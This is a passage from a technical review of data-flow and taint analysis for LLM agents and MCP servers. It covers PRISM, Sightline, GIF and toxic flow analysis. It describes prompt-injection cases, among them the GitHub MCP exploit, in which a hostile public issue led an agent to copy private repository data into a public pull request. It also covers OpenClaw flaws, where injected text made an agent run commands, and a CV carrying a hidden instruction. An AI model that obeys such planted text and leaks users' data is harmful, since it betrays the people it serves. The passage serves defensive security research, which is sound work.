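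The design also assigns each user a permission level, such as read-only or administrator, but the rule for reporting a leak compares only identities. If a supervisor may read every ticket, the analyser will report a leak in each of the many places where her data meets a colleague's, even though the company intended the sharing. Sen and Liu acknowledge that their analysis reports too much because it doesn't account for access rules that apply while the application runs.

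The only evidence so far comes from one small program. Sen and Liu wrote a version of the calendar example in Rust, replacing the cache with a shared in-memory table. In about 150 milliseconds, the analyser flagged the three objects through which the data could leak and nothing else. Sen and Liu had listed each user's inputs by hand, so the test didn't cover the automatic search for inputs that they propose. The test also can't show how many false alarms the analyser would raise in a real application, because the program was built to contain one leak.

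The code alone may not show whether data can leak. In the paper's longer code example, the two users connect to the cache through different network ports. The paper describes both connections as reaching the same cache, but on most servers two ports would mean two separate caches and therefore no leak. Whether the users share a cache depends on how the administrator has set up the server, which the program doesn't specify.

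Sen and Liu leave this to dynamic testing, which they have planned but not yet built. They intend to run an application with several simulated users and record which data each user's session accesses under the real access rules. If a suspected path doesn't appear in those runs, they will lower its priority but keep it, since another run might use it. They then plan to replay the suspicious accesses in different orders, because some leaks occur only when two users' requests arrive in a particular sequence. A leak that appears in a replay would give developers a repeatable test.

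### Flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server carries out tool calls from LLM applications, so the arguments that a model writes go directly into the server's code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 disclosed vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. In 43 of them (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation without an adequate check. The most common results were running commands (27 cases) and opening files outside the permitted folder (9). Repairs took 37 days on average, and 4 of the 41 repairs examined left the flaw exploitable. A company that installs a repaired server should therefore test for the flaw again.

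The 81% figure covers flaws that people have found and disclosed. It may overstate this type's share of all flaws, because researchers have good tools for finding unchecked input and long experience of looking for it. A server that returns too much data to the wrong person is harder to recognise from its code.

General-purpose analysers miss most of these flaws. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five tools on 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found 1 with its default rules, Semgrep found 8, Snyk Code found 10 and MCPScan found 11. The researchers' own tool, MCP-BiFlow, found 30.

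The main difficulty is finding the source, the point where outside data enters the code. A conventional web application usually declares in a standard way which functions receive outside data. In an MCP server, however, one function may receive every tool call and pass it to another function based on the tool's name. Of the 200 servers Hou and colleagues examined by hand, only 84 declared their tools in the most direct style. MCP-BiFlow first works out which function handles each tool, then labels that function's arguments as sources.

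It also traces data in the other direction. Here the sources are files, logs, web pages and other content that the server reads, and the sink is the tool result, because it leaves the server and enters the model's input. This direction matters for leaks because private data can reach the LLM application before the model writes anything, as when a database server returns Maria's card number along with her payment date.

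Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 repositories. The tool reported 549 groups of suspected flaws, and the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers. Of these paths, 111 led to code execution, 5 to database queries and 2 to network requests. The scan therefore gives little indication of how often servers return private data they should withhold.

In the first round, the researchers rejected 216 of the 549 groups of warnings, mostly because an outsider couldn't control the dangerous part of the operation. In 122 of the rejected groups, the user's input didn't control where a network request went, and in another 53, the developer or the configuration had fixed the target. In 21, a check in the code already blocked the attack. A reviewer therefore has to check whether an outsider can control the dangerous part of the operation and whether the code already blocks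 the attack.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 flaws by running the servers. Its static stage uses CodeQL with added rules for MCP, which suggests that CodeQL can follow the data and did badly in the earlier comparison because its default rules lacked the right sources.

The three large scans use "confirmed" in different senses, so their totals are not comparable.

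| Scan | Repositories | Confirmed | Basis for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4,772 | 7 | Developers agreed that the flaw was real |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 118 | The researchers reviewed the evidence by hand |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | 106 | The researchers ran the server and observed the effect |

### Where static analysis stops

The ten-line program is easy to analyse because each call names the function it runs. In an agent, the model usually returns the name of a tool, and the program looks up that name in a table, with a line such as `tools[name](arguments)`. The analyser cannot determine which function will run. If it assumes that any tool in the table could run, it reports paths that may never occur, but it misses real paths if it ignores the call.

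Python makes this worse because a program can load new code or create functions while it runs. TaintP2X's blind spots include such techniques, according to He and colleagues, who note that LLM applications use them often. Recognising common ways of looking up a function helps an analyser a good deal. When Hou and colleagues switched off the part of MCP-BiFlow that does this, confirmed findings in their review set fell from 424 to 287. But recognising common patterns doesn't help with a server that creates its tool functions at run time.

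Closed components cause a similar gap. If the company stored its invoices with an outside document service, `load` would request each file from that service. The analyser could follow the file name into the request but couldn't tell whether the service checks who is asking. The analyst would have to write a data-flow summary from the service's documentation, and the results would be only as reliable as that summary. The same applies to an MCP server that another firm runs.

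Permissions are often set outside the code as well. Suppose the support assistant queries the customer database with a login that can read only the current customer's record. The program may contain a path from any record to the email tool, but the database will not return Ben's record while the assistant is answering Carl. If an administrator later gives the assistant a login with full access, the same path could expose Ben's record, yet an analysis of the code would give the same result as before because the code has not changed.

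A static analysis also doesn't produce a working demonstration. To get one for the ten-line program, the tester could put a harmless file containing a planted marker outside the invoice folder of a test server, file tickets as an ordinary customer, and check the recorded mail for the marker. The reported path helps design this test because it identifies the ticket's text as the input to vary and line 2 as the place to record which file the program opens. If the marker arrives in an email to the customer, the path does expose data in that test setup. If it doesn't, the recorded file names show whether the model ever output the name of a file that wasn't an invoice.

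## Tracing data through the model call

A single data-flow summary can't describe every model call, because the same model may copy a placeholder's contents into its output for one prompt and not use them for another. Newer methods therefore work out a separate summary for each call.

### Two crude answers

Suppose the support assistant writes its replies from a template with three placeholders:

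```
Answer the customer's question in one or two sentences.
Ticket: {ticket}
Customer record: {record}
Note from a past ticket: {note}
```

The program fills the prompt with Maria's question about her last payment, her database record, and a note about Ben, which the assistant retrieved because he once asked something similar. The model replies, "Your last payment went through on 3 March." This reply uses Maria's question and record but not the note. Without information about the model, an analyser can treat either all three inputs or none of them as flowing into the reply.

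| Placeholder | Did the reply use it? | If everything flows | If nothing flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's ticket | Yes | Label kept, correctly | Label lost |
| Maria's record | Yes | Label kept, correctly | Label lost |
| Note about Ben | No | Label kept, wrongly | Label dropped, correctly |

If the analyser assumes that everything in the prompt flows into the reply, the email to Maria carries Ben's label, and the analyser falsely warns that his data may reach her. If the assistant saves the reply as a new note, the note carries Ben's label too, and so does every later reply whose prompt includes it. After enough tickets, most emails carry the labels of unrelated customers, and the analyst can't pick out a real leak. Xu and colleagues call this label creep, and *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls it taint explosion.

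If the analyser assumes that no data flows through the model call, it removes the false warning but also every true one. If the model had put Ben's address in the email, the analyser would have reported nothing, because it drops the label on his data at the call.

Assuming that everything flows is the better of the two. In calls from 2,103 repository families (a family is a repository together with its copies), Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of placeholders did not reach the output. For a single call, the assumption is right for about seven in eight placeholders, and it never misses a true flow. A better summary has to remove false labels while losing very few true ones.

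### Labelling what the output kept

PRISM, the method in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, compares each placeholder with what the model wrote. It describes a model call as

*o = M(T[p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>])*

where *T* is the prompt template, *p<sub>1</sub>* to *p<sub>n</sub>* are the values in the placeholders, *M* is the model and *o* is its output. The support prompt has *n* = 3. For each *p<sub>i</sub>*, the task is to decide whether its content shows up in *o*.

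PRISM grades how much of the content survives on five levels. The examples here are from the support assistant.

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The exact words | The reply repeats Maria's address as stored |
| L3 | The meaning, in other words | "I can't get in" becomes "The customer has a login problem" |
| L2 | The main points | A long ticket becomes a two-sentence summary |
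| L1 | A decision, score or category | A payment history becomes "refund: no" |
| L0 | Nothing visible | The note about Ben leaves no trace |

PRISM also distinguishes three forms of output: natural language, structured data such as JSON, and executable text such as code, database queries or shell commands. The form matters because a command may run if it appears in a tool call, but not if it is quoted in a sentence to Dana.

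Two of the researchers drafted 15 labels from these levels and forms. They added ten more after reading 200 randomly chosen pairs of placeholder and output, and none after a second round of reading. The 25 labels include Fragment Copy, Translation and Code Snippet, and a placeholder can have several labels.

PRISM reduces the labels to a yes-or-no answer. A placeholder does not flow if all its labels are among these four: Ignored, Missing Context, Missing Capabilities and Policy Refusal. Otherwise, it flows. Missing Context and Missing Capabilities cover cases where the model lacked the information or the tools to use the placeholder. In the support prompt, the record's payment date appears in the reply, so the record flows. The note's only label is Ignored, so the note does not flow and Ben's label does not pass through the call.

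The researchers built and tested the labels on 8,119 pairs from public Python applications. An automated agent located each model call, inferred a plausible value for every placeholder from the surrounding code, and ran the prompt. Language models from three families then labelled the pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1, or 0.72 with human experts included. The researchers estimate a 0.09% chance of encountering behaviour that needs a new label. The agreement scores show that different raters apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels are right, because all the raters see only the prompt and the output and could overlook the same subtle influence.

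A harder test is whether the labels help find vulnerabilities. The researchers asked whether an attacker who controls a placeholder can affect a dangerous operation later in the program, such as running a command. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are real) with recall (the share of real flows the method reports).

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Assume that everything flows | 47.5% |
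| Ask a language model to judge from the code | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 81.7% |

Assuming that everything flows gives perfect recall, so an F1 of 47.5% implies a precision of about 31%, meaning that roughly seven in ten warnings were false. PRISM's score depends on two steps. The labels show only whether a placeholder reaches the model's output, and a language model then judges from the code whether that output reaches the dangerous operation. The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to the second step.

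The labels save less work when data from most placeholders flows through the model call, which is the usual case. A separate experiment used PRISM to remove irrelevant lines from a backward slice, the set of program lines that can affect a prompt. In 263 of 295 files, no variable fed only ignored placeholders, so there was nothing to remove. The average reduction was 1.1% over all files and 23% in the 14 files where PRISM removed lines. A manual check of all 70 removed lines found none that mattered.

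### Six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw

The researchers also tried PRISM on OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant written in TypeScript. For six prompt-injection flaws they could still reproduce, they compared the code before and after each fix. In CVE-2026-22175, an attacker's message enters a placeholder, the model turns it into a request to run a command, and the agent runs the command, which exposes the computer's password file. In CVE-2026-27001, the hostile text enters through the working directory's path.

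In all six vulnerable versions, the hostile text received the label Content Expansion, meaning the model had produced new content from it. In the patched versions, five of the labels changed to Ignored and one to Policy Refusal. PRISM therefore flagged every vulnerable version and cleared every patched one.

This is encouraging, particularly because the researchers had developed the labels on Python programs. But the sample has only six flaws, and a method that detects just 61% of such flaws would still find all six about one time in twenty. The sample also leaves out flaws that the researchers could no longer reproduce because newer models resist them.

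PRISM's results for the patched versions do not fully confirm the repair. The label Ignored means only that the model did not visibly use a particular hostile text in a recorded run. The label does not cover other texts, and a company that switches to another model would need new labels. Policy Refusal means that the model read the text and declined to act on it, but the model might not decline every time.

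### Reading the model's attention

Labelling placeholders with a language model is slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues measured about 13 seconds and four cents per placeholder for one labeller, and reaching a consensus takes several labellers. Their tool, Sightline, takes 0.12–0.20 seconds for a whole call because it runs a model once over the recorded prompt and reply and measures the model's attention.

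Most LLMs are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each one. At every layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head takes more information from tokens with higher weights. All other operations work on each token separately, so information from the note about Ben can reach the reply only through attention.

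Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let *a<sub>ts</sub>* be the weight that a head at token *t* gives to an earlier token *s*. If the numbers for *s* change by a tiny amount *δ*, the head's output at *t* changes by at most about

*a<sub>ts</sub> · c<sub>ts</sub> · δ*

where *c<sub>ts</sub>* depends on the model's parameters and the text. If the weight is zero, a tiny change at *s* has no effect through that head. Applying the bound layer by layer gives the main theorem: if no chain of attention links leads from a placeholder to the output, a tiny change in the placeholder has no effect on the output. This is what "no first-order flow" means. Xu and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

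The theorem rarely clears a placeholder in practice, because a transformer gives nearly every token at least a little attention. Xu and colleagues prove that it is unsafe to treat very faint attention as none, because a placeholder's content helps determine how much attention it attracts. For example, a model might barely attend to the field "account frozen: no" in Maria's record, yet write a completely different reply if the value were "yes". In their mathematical example, a head gives a token a weight of about two billionths, but changing the token's value raises the weight to nearly 1 and reverses the output.

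Such cases may be rare. Xu and colleagues recorded 11,746 true flows for one model, Qwen3-8B, and each had a weight of at least 0.01 in at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads. But this evidence comes from ordinary prompts, and such cases are still possible in theory.

Strong attention to a token is also weak evidence that the token affected the answer, since a head can attend to it and pass on no information from it, or two heads can cancel each other out. In one recorded call, the model attended to a placeholder containing a delimiter (a string that separates parts of a text), but its answer depended only on the user's query.

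Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use. For each placeholder and head, it records the average and peak attention from the reply, and the placeholder's share of the head's attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per placeholder. A simple statistical model combines them into one score. In the delimiter example, the query scores +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

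Three language models produced the training labels using PRISM's definition of a flow and its labelling procedure, so Sightline could have learned their mistakes. To test Sightline without relying on a labeller, Xu and colleagues put unique names, words, numbers and URLs into placeholders. The inserted value appeared verbatim in 476 outputs, which proves a flow in each, and Sightline reported all 476.

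### Why simpler measures fail

A more direct test is to delete a placeholder and see whether the reply changes. This works badly when the prompt contains the same information twice. If Maria's payment date is in both the ticket and the record, deleting either one may leave the reply unchanged, even though the date came from the prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value and checking how well each method ranked the real value above an unrelated piece of text. Guessing would score 50%. Deletion scored 54.0–68.8%, depending on the model, and Sightline scored 99.0–100%.

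GIF, the method of Štorek and colleagues, measures influence in bits. It adds small random changes *U* to the numbers that represent a piece of the prompt, and estimates how much the next token *Y* reveals about them:

*I(U; Y) = H(average distribution of Y) − average H(distribution of Y)*

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the changes don't affect the model's choice of the next token, the two terms are equal and the flow is zero. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the instruction and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria.

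The measure describes small changes around one fixed prompt, which makes it unreliable when the model is confident. If a record leads the model to answer "no" with near certainty, a small change leaves the answer at "no", and the measured flow is close to zero even though a different record might have produced "yes". Confident answers are common. For one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF scored 62.5–75.3% in Xu and colleagues' ranking test, and Sightline scored 90.9–96.0%.

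Štorek and colleagues report much better results for GIF, including near-perfect recall. But they tested it on agents facing injections and privacy risks, whereas Xu and colleagues tested their own implementation of GIF on calls from ordinary programs. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, which a summary is supposed to reduce.

### How calibration limits misses

Since no attention score can prove that a placeholder is unused, Sightline controls how often it is wrong. The user chooses an acceptable rate of misses, *α*, and Sightline sets its threshold from *n* families of repositories with known flows:

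1. It draws one call with a true flow from each family, and then one of that call's true flows.
2. It sorts the scores of these *n* flows from lowest to highest.
3. It computes *k = α(n + 1)*, rounded down, and makes the *k*-th lowest score the threshold.
4. It reports any placeholder that scores at or above the threshold, and removes the label of any that scores below it.

With 1,000 families and *α* = 1%, *k* is 10. If a true flow from a new application behaves like another draw from the same pool, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1%.

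Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on older data and tested it on the 2,103 new families with four models. The table shows the share of spurious flows (labels that the output did not need) that each method removed at a miss rate of about 1%. For the last column, they set Sightline's threshold on the older data instead of the new families.

| Model | Sightline | Best other method | Sightline, older calibration data |
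|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

Nemotron probably does worst because only 4 of its 42 layers use ordinary attention. Many of the others pass information between tokens by another mechanism, which Sightline doesn't read.

Suppose an application has 1,000 placeholders, of which about 870 flow and 130 don't. Assuming that they all flow gives 130 false labels. Sightline would remove between 57 and 85 of those false labels but miss about 9 real flows. That is probably a good trade for an analyst who has to read the warnings, but nine missed flows may be too many for a company that wants assurance that no customer record can leak.

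Many companies use commercial models whose attention they can't inspect. Sightline can run the recorded prompt and reply through an open model instead. When Xu and colleagues treated each of their four models as closed and ran its calls through the others, accuracy changed by −4.2 to +3.2 points. But all four are small open models, so the test doesn't show that they would work as well for calls to a much larger commercial model.

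### What the 1% covers

The guarantee is an average over call sites, the places in programs where a model call occurs. An application whose prompts are unusually difficult could therefore lose many more than 1% of its flows, while easier applications keep the average down.

Confident answers are one group in which Sightline misses more flows. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B, with the threshold set to miss 5% of flows overall, it missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth solves this problem. At the 1% setting, this kept misses below 1% in every fifth while still removing 42.5–61.0% of the spurious flows.

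The guarantee also requires the new call sites to resemble the ones used for calibration. Xu and colleagues used public code and had a language model supply the placeholder values, because they couldn't record real ones at this scale. Three researchers judged 95 of 100 of these values plausible. The miss rate stayed near 1% when the calibration data came from the older collection, which suggests that the method tolerates some differences. A company can make a close match more likely by calibrating on its own recorded calls, if it has enough of them with reliable labels.

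An attacker breaks the requirement by choosing a ticket for its effect instead of drawing it at random from ordinary tickets. The attacker can affect Sightline's measurement without controlling Ben's note, because the ticket shapes the reply and Sightline measures attention from the reply. The proof therefore gives no 1% limit for hostile tickets.

Xu and colleagues ran one experiment with attack text, in which they replayed tool calls from an agent under attack in AgentDojo, the shared set of simulated tasks. With the threshold set to miss 5% of flows, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels. They then applied a rule that blocks an action with outside effects, such as sending an email, if the action carries a label from an untrusted source, and the rule blocked all 34 attack actions.

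These results don't show how Sightline would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Xu and colleagues report no test with inputs chosen to defeat the scoring. The attack texts were meant to hijack the agent, not to mislead Sightline, and the calibration data came from the same set of attacks. The test was also not very demanding, since even the weaker methods in the comparison let through at most one of the 34 actions on average. With no failures in 34 attempts, the true failure rate could still be around 8%.

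For the support assistant, the 1% figure is a reasonable guide to accidental leaks, such as Ben's details turning up in a reply to an honest question from Maria. If an outsider might have written the ticket to cause a leak, the analyst can use Sightline's scores to decide which warnings to read first, but shouldn't dismiss a path because Sightline removed its label.

### Influence is not disclosure

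Suppose the company adds a refund check. The program puts Maria's whole record into a prompt for the model to decide whether she qualifies, and the model outputs "No". The record determined the answer, so it flows to the output under the definition that PRISM and Sightline share. But the answer doesn't contain her address or card number, and nobody could work them out from it, so it would be wrong to report this flow as a leak of her card number.

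A one-word answer can disclose private information, as when Carl asks whether Ben has an overdue balance and the assistant says "Yes". PRISM would label this answer L1, the same as a harmless one-word answer, since each reduces a record to a decision. Whether the answer is harmful depends on what was asked and who receives it, which the label doesn't record.

The size of the answer limits how much it can reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit in a system that attaches a type and a security label to each piece of data. If the system forces a model's output to be "yes" or "no", a company's rules can allow that output in places where they would forbid free text.

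But the limit applies to each answer separately. Sixteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 65,536 possibilities, and a century has about 36,500 days, so sixteen well-chosen questions are enough to find someone's date of birth. A company that allows one-bit answers about private records also has to limit how many answers a person can get.

The one-bit limit is the most that an answer could reveal, whereas GIF measures, also in bits, how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt. When the model gives nearly all its probability to the answer that Ben has an overdue balance, GIF may measure almost no flow, even though Carl learns what he wanted to know.

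An agent can also reveal private information through its choice of actions. If the support assistant contacts the debt-collection team only about customers with overdue balances, anyone who sees that it sent a message learns that the customer owes money, even if the message contains no customer data. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation in their system, which controls data that goes directly into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Preventing such inferences would essentially bar an agent that has read private data from using any tool whose effects outsiders can see.

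Planted markers don't catch this kind of disclosure, because the answer "Yes" doesn't contain the marker from Ben's record. The tester can instead prepare two copies of Ben's record that differ only in whether he has an overdue balance, and run Carl's question several times with each. If the answers or tool calls that Carl can see differ consistently between the two copies, he can use them to learn whether Ben's balance is overdue.

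## Finding dangerous combinations of tools

An agent can leak data through a combination of tools even if each tool works correctly. An analyst can look for dangerous combinations using only a description of what each tool does, without its source code. This helps when other firms run the tools, as with many MCP servers.

### Three labels and a graph

The analyst looks for three abilities: bringing in untrusted text, reading private data, and sending data out. The combination is usually called the "lethal trifecta", a name from Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent with all three is at risk because whoever writes the untrusted text may be able to make the agent read private data and send it out. One tool can have several of these abilities. For example, a tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted text and can also send data out, because the address it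 requests can contain private text.

The support assistant's three tools get these labels:

| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query the customer database | No | Yes | No |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |

The ticket tool has two labels because strangers can write tickets and customers put private details in them.

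In the graph, each tool is a point, and an arrow from tool A to tool B means that the agent can call B while A's result is still in the model's input. The support assistant's model can call any tool at any time, so arrows run from every tool to every tool, including itself. An analyser that searches this graph for sequences joining all three labels flags two:

1. **Ticket, database, email.** A hostile ticket leads the assistant to fetch another customer's record and email it to the attacker.
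2. **Ticket, another ticket, email.** A hostile ticket leads the assistant to open someone else's ticket and email its contents.

The private data can also come first. If Dana has just asked about Ben's record, the record is already in the model's input when the assistant opens a hostile ticket in the same conversation.

Like ordinary taint analysis, this search can't distinguish Maria receiving her own payment date from Carl receiving Ben's address. It also misses over-exposure in agents that read no untrusted text, because over-exposure requires only private data and a way to disclose it.

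### Toxic flow analysis

The best-known method of this kind is toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs (2025) released as a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would cause a security violation, even if each tool is harmless by itself. Snyk, which sells security software, announced its purchase of Invariant in June 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). Snyk now maintains the scanner as Agent Scan and offers companies a product, Evo, that collects its results. Snyk therefore has a commercial interest in presenting toxic flows as common and its scanner as good at finding them.

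The scanner reads the settings of agents installed on a computer, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, to find their MCP servers. It starts the servers that run locally, gets each server's list of tools, and sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis. Starting a server runs its code, so a malicious server could do harm before the scan ends. Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in an isolated environment. The method can also use records of what an agent did in production.

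Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink, which is a tool that can send information to an attacker or make it public. A destructive flow needs an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* adds that the analysis can score each flow by the sensitivity of the data, the ease of the attack, the breadth of access and the type of sink. These descriptions don't explain how Snyk's service chooses the labels or calculates the scores, so outsiders can judge the method only by its results.

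An analyser can determine whether a data leak flow exists without going through every combination of tools. Invariant argues that an analyst has to consider them all, because an agent may use any of them, and twenty tools have over a million combinations (2<sup>20</sup>). But if the agent can call its tools in any order, a flow exists whenever each of the three labels appears somewhere among the tools. The arrows in the graph matter only if the program restricts the order, as the ten-line program does. When the order is unrestricted, the result depends entirely on whether the labels are right.

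### How accurate are the labels?

Nobody appears to have independently measured the accuracy of Snyk's toxic-flow warnings. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites Snyk's own figures of 90–100% recall and no false alarms on 100 harmless skills, but notes that Snyk has published no labelled test set that others could rerun. Those figures are also for agent skills, not combinations of tools. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers ran MCP-scan on malicious servers they had built, and it detected only four, all with hostile text in their tool descriptions. That experiment tested whether the scanner recognises malicious servers, but a toxic flow can occur even when none of the servers is malicious.

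The closest evidence comes from *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which describes a similar system. A language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and assigned the same three kinds of label. Three human reviewers judged that 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct, and that it had assigned 98.0% of the labels it should have. But the reviewers worked mainly from the model's summaries and reasoning, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

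The labels also look much less reliable once someone runs the tools. The descriptions suggested that 5,666 tools had at least one of the three abilities, but Zhao and colleagues confirmed this for only 1,062 when they ran them. The rest can't all be counted as false alarms, because about 30% of the servers required outside services that the researchers couldn't access, and others needed complex setups or didn't run reliably.

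Only two of the 1,360 servers had confirmed tools of all three kinds. Checking servers one at a time would therefore miss most of the dangerous combinations, which arise when a user connects several servers to the same agent.

### The GitHub case

GitHub's own MCP server combines all three abilities. It lets an agent work with GitHub repositories, which store software projects and can be public or private. The server acts with the permissions of the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent may be able to read private repositories as well as public ones.

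In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described how private data could leave by this route. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They connected it to Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus. The data took this path:

1. **Public issue.** An outsider files an issue, which is normally a bug report, in the public repository. Anyone on GitHub can do this.
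2. **Agent.** The user asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent reads the outsider's text, which contains instructions aimed at it.
3. **Private repository.** The agent follows the instructions and reads the user's private repositories, bringing their contents into the model's input.
4. **Public pull request.** The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and includes the private data. Anyone can now read it.

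The published data included the name of a private project, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America. The attacker didn't need a password or a flaw in the server's code. The private data became public because the same agent had access to both private and public locations.

Invariant says its analyser found the flow. The prediction was that a stranger's text could cause the server's tools, used together, to publish private data. The demonstration showed this happening with one model, one client and one set of repositories. It meets the four conditions for a confirmed exposure, because private data travelled the whole path, the attacker did only what any GitHub user can do, and the public had no right to the data.

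The case is weaker evidence about the analyser. Invariant doesn't report how many other flows the analyser flagged, how many of those were false alarms, or how often the attack works, and it names no real victim. It states that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model, but its experiments focused on Claude Desktop.

Invariant also argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone. GitHub has nevertheless made the path harder to use. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking calls that contain detectable secrets, such as credentials. The scan would probably have missed the salary, which is an ordinary number. In December, GitHub let users enable only selected tools and added an optional lockdown mode. GitHub says that in this mode the agent sees public issues and comments only from people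 who can change the repository's code. This removes most of the untrusted text, but a maintainer who uses lockdown mode can't have the agent sort bug reports from strangers.

### When a flagged sequence can't leak

A flagged sequence may be impossible because of permissions that the tool descriptions don't mention. If the user in the GitHub case had given the server access only to the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones. The server would still offer the same tools with the same descriptions, so an analyser that relied on those descriptions would raise the same warning.

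User approval can also stop the sequence. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user before each tool call, and a careful user might notice that a request about bug reports had led the agent into a private repository. But according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and then stop watching what the agent does.

The model may also refuse. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from tools whose abilities they had confirmed, set the client to run without asking for approval, and tried each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The chain that never leaked joined a web reader, a tool for work plans and a tool that names music collections. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to combine tools that have little to do with each other. A graph that shows only which tools an agent can call doesn't show how likely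 the model is to combine them.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested one common chain with several models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75. The choice of model can affect whether a flagged sequence leaks. But the researchers used only three hostile texts and didn't adapt them to the models that resisted. Even for those texts, a model that leaked nothing in 75 runs could have a true leak rate of up to about 4%.

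### When a real path goes unflagged

The opposite error occurs when a description is wrong or missing. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. According to their detector, 9.93% of the tools didn't match their descriptions, and another 11.30% had none. The most common mismatch was a tool that could do less than described, and most mismatches weren't leaks.

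Some did hide a path, however. One tool was described as only echoing a message, but its code added a secret key to the reply. An analyser that relied on the description would not label the tool as reading private data. If the agent's other tools could only fetch web pages and send email, the agent would have all three abilities, but the analyser would detect only two. Another tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploaded the file to an outside service, so a single call could expose a document without any hostile text.

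Scanners rarely catch such tools. Shi and colleagues created 40 tools with hidden leaks, and Agent Scan raised a warning of at least medium severity for five. They were testing for false descriptions, not toxic flows, but a toxic flow analysis based on those descriptions would have the same false information. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Cisco scanner that looks for signs of attack in the tool list did no better than chance. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of those without. An analyst needs the tool's source code or a record of what it does when it runs to find what a description leaves out.

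### When nearly everything is flagged

Suppose the company gives the support assistant two more tools. One fetches web pages, which brings in untrusted text and can send data out. The other reads the assistant's notes on past tickets, which contain private data and text that strangers wrote. If *u*, *p* and *s* are the numbers of tools that bring in untrusted text, read private data and send data out, the number of flagged sequences is

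*u × p × s*

With the original three tools, this is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, and with five tools it is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. An agent with 20 tools could easily have over a hundred flagged sequences, and a list that long doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Snyk's scores are meant to solve this, but they would need to reflect permissions and the model's behaviour to separate the likely leaks from the rest.

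*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of agent skills, suggests that many such warnings may be false alarms. Its static analysis flagged 809 listings in which sensitive data could cross a trust boundary. Most of these warnings came from combinations that created a possible path for data to leave, but the researchers saw no data take that path. Some of those paths may still leak data with inputs the researchers didn't try.

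### Whether a possible path is reason enough to act

A company can remove a permission before any leak happens. Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the three-part combination, because nobody can list every way to phrase a hostile instruction. He considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure, which is reasonable when an attacker can try again by filing more tickets.

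This argument is convincing when the agent doesn't need the permission. If the support assistant never uses web pages to answer tickets, removing the web tool doesn't affect its work and cuts the flagged sequences from 18 to 6. The company then doesn't need to know whether any of the 12 removed sequences would have worked, or worry that a new model might follow instructions that the old one refused.

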